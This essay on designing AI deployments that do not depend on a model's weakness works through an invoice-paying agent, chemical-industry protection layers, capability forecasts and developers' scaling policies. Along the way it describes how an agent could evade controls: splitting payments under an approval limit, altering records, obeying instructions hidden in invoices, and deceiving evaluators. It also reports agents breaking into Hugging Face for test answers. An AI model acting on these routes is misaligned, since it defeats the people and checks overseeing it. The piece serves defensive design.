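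Deciding when to refuse is difficult too. The constitution acknowledges that Claude often has limited context, cannot always check what people tell it, and may be the target of deliberate deception. During a disputed election, both sides would tell a military AI that the other was staging a coup. *Three Ways to Make Claude's Constitution Better* criticises the constitution for leaving it extremely unclear how Claude is expected to behave when the people in charge of it are illegitimate. An AI that refuses too readily would also be dangerous, because enemies could trick it into disobeying lawful orders.

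Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI for coups, along with technical checks for secret loyalties in AI models. These checks are necessary even when a model's stated principles are excellent, because a secretly disloyal model would state the same ones.

### What speed changes

Davidson also objects that people would see gradual disempowerment happening and respond, perhaps with AI's help. That is reasonable if the process takes decades. Voters could elect different governments, courts could settle test cases, and unions could bargain over each stage of automation.

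Faster progress leaves less time for any of this and makes a coup easier. At the pace METR measured, a group with a six-month lead would have AI that could complete tasks about three times as long as those anyone else's AI could complete. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a country or company might turn a temporary lead like this into permanent dominance.

Governments would probably take longer to replace soldiers than office workers, because replacing soldiers requires building robots. They could therefore replace analysts, auditors and clerks years earlier. Soldiers could still refuse an order, but fewer people would be in a position to discover an unlawful plan and warn them about it.

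South Korea's institutions worked quickly by ordinary standards. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon after four months, and the Supreme Court gave its first final verdict on his crimes after 19 months. If the length of task AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months, which is METR's pace, it would slightly more than double in four months and grow nearly fortyfold in 19 months.

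## How can a deployment be designed so that it does not rely on weakness?

Courts and legislatures take months or years to respond to new AI abilities, but an organisation can redesign its own use of AI in advance. It doesn't have to predict when the system will improve. It supposes that the system can already do the whole job, and a good deal more, then checks what would still prevent harm. This takes five steps:

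1. List every reason the deployment is safe, including reasons that nobody has written down.
2. Mark each reason that assumes the system cannot do something.
3. Suppose that the system can do all of those things.
4. Replace or reinforce whatever no longer works.
5. Give each remaining safeguard an owner, a measurement and an expiry condition, which is an event after which the organisation stops counting on it.

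### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay about 2,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent reads invoices from email, compares them with purchase orders, updates suppliers' bank details and sends payments. The agent has run for a year without a serious loss. The finance director asks her staff why it has never sent a large sum to the wrong account, and they give six reasons.

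| Reason staff give | What the agent must be unable to do | What the company changes |
|---|---|---|
| It loses track of long jobs | Carry out a plan with many steps | Stops counting this as protection |
| It has never found the bank password in the shared folder | Search the folder and use the password | Moves the password out of the agent's reach |
| A clerk approves payments above $5,000 | Split payments, or fake a convincing invoice | Caps each supplier's monthly total and tests the clerk |
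| An accountant checks the account every month | Alter the records the accountant reads | Gets statements directly from the bank |
| IT staff can switch it off | Do serious damage before they notice | Limits how much it can lose in a day |
| The account holds little money | Move money in from other accounts | Lets only a person top up the account |

The first two reasons rest entirely on weakness. The clerk's approval rests on it partly, because an agent could split $49,000 into ten payments of $4,900 and none would reach the clerk. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, sort safety claims into types, including capability-based and constraint-based, and expect real claims to belong to more than one. The clerk's approval belongs to both of these, because it is a constraint that works only while the agent is bad at getting around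 it.

The director has to drop these assumptions together, because an agent that could find and use the password could probably alter the accountant's records too. If she supposes only that the agent can find the password, she may feel safe because she expects the accountant to notice the missing money.

The agent could cause a loss without bad intentions. A fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice, or the agent might bypass a check to clear a backlog, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers.

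### Which safeguards earn credit

In layer of protection analysis, chemical engineers consider one possible accident at a time and count a safeguard as reducing its risk only if it qualifies as an "independent protection layer". The method began inside several companies and became widely known through a 2001 book from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

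According to the consultancy Primatech, such a layer must at least be effective, independent and auditable. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* gives the example of a pressurised tank. If the liquid falls too low, pressure can escape and burst the equipment downstream. A controller normally prevents this by closing a valve. A separate low-level alarm also counts as a layer because it has its own connections and hardware, inspectors can test it, it works at least 90% of the time, and it detects this particular danger.

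Under this rule, a safeguard in an AI deployment earns credit only if it is specified for a particular harm, is independent of the other safeguards and of the agent, and can be tested. Primatech notes that the same safeguard can qualify for one accident and not for another. The manufacturer's clerk, for example, may earn credit against duplicate invoices but not against split payments.

Two checks give much less protection if they depend on the same information. Suppose fraudsters try to change a supplier's bank details ten times a year. A clerk phones the supplier to confirm each change, and the bank checks that the account name matches. If each check independently misses one fraud in ten, about one fraud a decade should succeed. But if both checks take the supplier's name and phone number from a file that the agent can edit, one false entry could make both miss a fraud. All ten attempts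 a year might then succeed.

The method is limited when applied to AI. A valve fails by chance, whether or not the alarm is also broken, but a capable agent, or a fraudster using one, can search for the one case in ten that gets through. A measured failure rate is therefore reliable only against attackers no more capable than the one used in the test.

### Choosing how much the agent does alone

Employers often give an agent more independence as it improves, without treating this as a separate decision. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy should be decided separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which the developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action.

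They define five levels of agent autonomy by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work and asks the agent for help. At each higher level in turn, the user is a collaborator who shares the work, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver, and finally an observer.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The manufacturer can adjust both, for instance by letting the agent match invoices unsupervised but giving it no way to change bank details.

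*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes rating capability and autonomy separately, so that an agent's ability "informs—but does not determine" how much it may do alone. The framework still sets a maximum level of autonomy for each level of ability, and that maximum rises as the agent improves. This makes sense for ordinary mistakes, which a better agent makes less often, but greater ability can be a reason to allow less autonomy when the risk is that an agent will cause harm deliberately or because someone has manipulated it.

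### Permissions, passwords and the off switch

The manufacturer should set each permission by how much harm the action could do and how easily someone could undo it. The agent can draft ledger entries alone, because staff can correct them. It can pay a known supplier the amount on a purchase order, up to a monthly cap. Changing a supplier's bank details could send every later payment to a thief, so a clerk first phones the supplier on a number from the signed contract. The agent has no access to the payment caps.

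A delay can make a permanent action reversible for a while. If the bank holds each payment to a new account for 24 hours, staff have a day to cancel it. Anthropic similarly distinguished between reversible and irreversible threats in its August risk report, which covers much larger harms, and argued separately about whether its safeguards would limit each kind.

An agent that makes payments should never hold the bank password. It should send each request to a small separate program, which holds the password and pays only when the request matches an approved order and stays within a spending cap. The program follows fixed rules, so a persuasive explanation from the agent doesn't affect whether it pays. The agent must not be able to edit the program or create approved orders.

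The off switch should also be outside the agent's reach. Staff can stop payments by cancelling the payment program's access at the bank, which works whatever the agent does, while a message telling the agent to stop works only if it obeys. Like OpenAI's halt system, cancelling access works only after someone notices a problem, so the company also limits how much could be lost before then. Each morning, a person puts enough money for that day's approved invoices, say $50,000, into the agent's account.

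However fast the agent acts, it cannot lose more than $50,000 in a day. But a fraud that went unnoticed for five working days could cost $250,000, so the person who tops up the account has to compare the bank's own statement with the orders before adding money.

### Keeping reviewers able to review

A manager can find out how well clerks review invoices by adding false ones to their queue and counting how many they catch. Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue used a similar method, placing a dangerous command among harmless permission requests.

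If the agent gets 0.1% of 2,000 monthly invoices wrong, about two real errors reach the clerks each month, so it would take about two years for them to receive 50. The manager could plant 50 in one quarter. If the clerks caught 40, their true catch rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. The planted errors would also raise the share of bad invoices from 0.1% to about 0.9%, which would give the clerks practice and a better reason to keep looking.

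The planted invoices need to resemble the fraud that worries the company. Clerks who notice misspelled names may miss a polished invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist. The manager should use a strong AI model to write some of the fakes, since a fraudster could do the same. The payment program needs a secret list of the fakes so that it never pays one that a clerk misses.

Automated safeguards need the same treatment. Anthropic set a goal of building a system that finds more ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal in October, nearly three months early, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. A test like this shows how a safeguard performs against a strong attack, which a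 record without incidents does not.

Clerks also need practice at the whole job, so one day a month they could pay invoices with the agent switched off. If a tenth of the month's invoices are urgent and each takes six minutes by hand, paying them would take 20 hours, which two clerks could manage. If the clerks have forgotten how to do this work, the finance director will hesitate to switch the agent off, however well the control works.

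### Owners, measurements and expiry conditions

Safeguards decay when nobody is responsible for them. *LOPA in Action* (Casarez, 2020) advises chemical plants to include each protection layer in the systems that managers already use to run the plant. The manufacturer could do this with one short table.

| Safeguard | Owner | Measurement | Expires when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call before bank details change | Purchasing manager | Planted false changes | Staff miss more than one in ten |
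| Clerk's review of invoices | Finance manager | Planted false invoices | Staff miss more than three in ten, or the model changes |
| Separate payment program | Head of IT | Attacks by a strong AI model | An attack succeeds, or someone adds a connection |
| Off switch at the bank | Treasurer | Timed monthly drill | A drill takes over ten minutes |

When a safeguard expires, the agent should lose the permission that depended on it until the owner restores or replaces the safeguard. Otherwise, the expiry condition only produces a warning that a busy manager can ignore.

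The manufacturer has to repeat the whole review whenever the model or its tools change. Chemical companies do something similar. *Lessons Learned from Application of LOPA throughout the Process Lifecycle* (Bridges, 2014) describes the use of layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to review changes to existing plants as well as new projects. AI makes this harder because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a supplier may make model updates that the system owner does not control. The manufacturer should ask for a fixed version and notice of any replacement. If the supplier refuses, the manufacturer can run the same set of tests every day and suspend payments when the results change. Lee and colleagues similarly propose linking safety claims to live measurements.

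A new tool can matter as much as a new model. Giving the invoice agent a web browser to look up suppliers' addresses also lets it send data out and receive instructions from strangers.

### How early the work has to start

Some safeguards take months to build, so the company has to begin before it needs them. Suppose its security staff estimate that getting from the invoice system into the company's main bank accounts would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. They treat a time horizon of 160 hours as the danger level. Public models have reached 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment and colleagues. The time left is

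doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ current horizon) = 3.6 × log₂(160 ÷ 27) ≈ 9.2 months

A safeguard that takes a year to build is already nearly three months late.

The company can work backwards to find when it should have started the work. The horizon grows about tenfold in 12 months, so the trigger should have been a horizon of about 16 hours. If the company checks only once every three months, models could pass the trigger just after a check, so the company should lower it to about 9 hours.

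The answer depends on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 89 days for progress since 2024. For progress since 2023, METR's estimates were 131 days with its newer set of tasks and 165 days with the older one.

| Doubling time | Time until the horizon reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|
| 1.8 months (twice the current pace) | 4.6 months |
| 89 days | 7.5 months |
| 3.6 months | 9.2 months |
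| 131 days | 11 months |
| 165 days | 14 months |

Only the slowest rate leaves enough time for a safeguard that takes a year. The fastest rate is hypothetical, but METR thinks AI research has been accelerating, so the doubling time could shrink before the nine months are over.

The starting point is uncertain too. In March, METR said its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. An error that large shifts the date by one doubling time, so the company might have anywhere from 5.6 to 12.8 months. At the time, METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. A danger level of 160 hours is far beyond what those tasks could measure.

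Forecasters have had trouble with this trend even over short periods. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March, a new model had raised it from about 5 hours to about 12, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Seven weeks after making her software forecasts, Cotra called them "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, but it used new and harder tasks, so that figure doesn't settle how far off the forecast was.

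A larger problem is that a theft needs to work only once, so a 50% success rate is too high a threshold for danger. By a rough estimate that assumes a constant failure rate, a model with a 48-hour horizon would complete the 160-hour break-in one time in ten, and models would reach that horizon in about three months. The company should therefore set its trigger at the point where a theft could first plausibly succeed.

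Since METR's tasks are mostly in software, the manufacturer would do better to test its own agent on harmless versions of the break-in and use METR's doubling time only as a guide to how quickly the results might change. If the manufacturer finds that the safeguard is already late, it can keep the old model, remove some of the agent's access, or have people do the riskiest step until the safeguard is ready.

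### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the argument a developer should be able to make once its models could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. At first, this argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to combine restrictions and code review, monitoring, evidence that models lack the tendency to deceive, and tests showing that they cannot commit irreversible sabotage. Even this stronger argument would rely partly on weakness, because the tests concern what the models are unable to do.

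Anthropic's policy is weaker on expiry conditions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It still promised to delay its own work if it had a clear lead with a highly capable model and could not show that catastrophic risk was contained.

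GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are fair, but a condition that a developer can set aside because its rivals are continuing will fail when competition is strongest, which is also when models are likely to improve fastest.

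Anthropic has also had trouble measuring its thresholds. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that it could not predict confidently whether its tests provided the safety buffer it had promised, which was based on a sixfold increase in scale. It also reported that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. At the current doubling time, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. The present policy partly makes up for the longer interval by requiring a new analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

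The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to react in time. Anthropic considers the threshold met if models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI doubling the pace of progress. In an August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that models had not crossed the threshold.

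On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Acting on a forecast is better than waiting for benchmarks to confirm it. Anthropic acknowledged in another filing that it had noticed an earlier significant acceleration only afterwards. But when it declared the threshold met, it was still "evaluating the implications". With an earlier trigger, it could have worked out the implications before they applied. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

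### Microsoft's draft code and evaluators inside companies

In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

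The code relies on training to make models follow it. It doesn't rely on models being weak, because a very capable model could follow it too. Microsoft could test the training by giving a model tasks that it can finish only by breaking a rule, and counting how often it abandons the task instead. Until Microsoft publishes such results, a company that uses its models shouldn't count the code as a protection layer.

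Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations, each working within an agreed scope. Evaluators with this access can examine a model that staff are already using, possibly months before the public learns that it exists.

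Embedded evaluators can find out whether a safeguard works, but they don't stop dangerous actions themselves, and neither arrangement gives them the power to halt a model. Both companies can also redact what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence on research acceleration. Anthropic's policy does set useful independence standards for reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them.

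### The cost of going slower than rivals

A company that limits its AI may lose business to one that doesn't. Amodei made this point about Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial", given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

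Competition seems to have affected the length of another limit. Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Two weeks is long enough to repeat a well-prepared safety review, but far too short to build a safeguard that takes a year.

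Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day waits would add only 84 days over six generations of models. He believes Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its rivals do. His arithmetic is a good argument against treating the wait as a solution, but the value of a delay also depends on how a company uses it. During the training delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, although that count does not separate serious problems from minor ones.

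For most companies that use AI, the burden is much smaller. Suppose 2% of the manufacturer's 2,000 monthly invoices come with new bank details. At ten minutes each, those 40 phone calls take less than seven hours a month. Having a person spend three minutes on every invoice would take 100 hours. Moving a password takes almost no effort. The agent can still do nearly all the work quickly because the manufacturer has slowed down only the few actions that could cause a large loss.

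AI developers face a harder choice because capability is what they sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore wants legislation that would also bind Anthropic's competitors. A legally required waiting period would remove much of the advantage companies gain by not waiting, at least among those it covers.

### Does every safeguard assume some limit?

A sceptic could accept all these measures and still object that each one relies on some weakness in the agent. The separate payment program works only if the agent cannot break into it, the phone call only if the agent cannot deceive both the clerk and the supplier, and the daily limit only if the agent cannot break into the bank. An AI that could do all of this would be safe only if it chose not to. On this view, developers should put their effort into making AI trustworthy.

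The objection is right about the long run. Clymer and colleagues also expected developers to move from arguing that their AI is incapable of harm or under control to arguing that it is trustworthy. But some assumptions are much safer than others. Before a company moves a password, it assumes that the agent can't search a folder, which many agents can already do. Afterwards, it assumes that the agent can't break into a bank, which has its own security staff and would affect thousands of customers if it failed.

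Relying on a model's trustworthiness doesn't avoid the problem either, because people have to establish it from evidence. They watch how the model behaves, read its reasoning and test it for hidden aims, but these checks only work if the model can't deceive them well enough to pass. Anthropic says in its policy that once models do much of the research behind its risk assessments and may be good at deception, reviewers should consider that much of the key evidence could be "suspect due to the possibility of manipulation by AI systems".

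External limits and trustworthiness support each other. Limits reduce the harm if developers have misjudged a model, and give them time to discover the mistake. Every set of limits probably has a gap, and a trustworthy model is less likely to search for it. Developers need better evidence for a stronger model, both that the limits work and that the model is trustworthy.

A company can completely remove its reliance on AI weakness for some routes to harm, for example by keeping the bank password off every machine the agent can reach. If the account holds $50,000, no plan that uses only that account can steal more. A program also can't perform actions it has no connection to perform, and some decisions count legally only when a particular person makes them. These protections last as long as nobody adds a new connection, moves the money or changes the law.

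Improving safeguards that depend on people and software being hard to fool can only delay their failure. Better training may help clerks recognise today's false invoices, and stronger monitors may catch today's disguised actions, but a more capable model could defeat both. Sandboxes and time limits on a halt have the same limitation. The manufacturer should guard against its largest possible losses with protections that do not rely on the model's weakness, and use the others where it can tolerate a safeguard failing before anyone notices.
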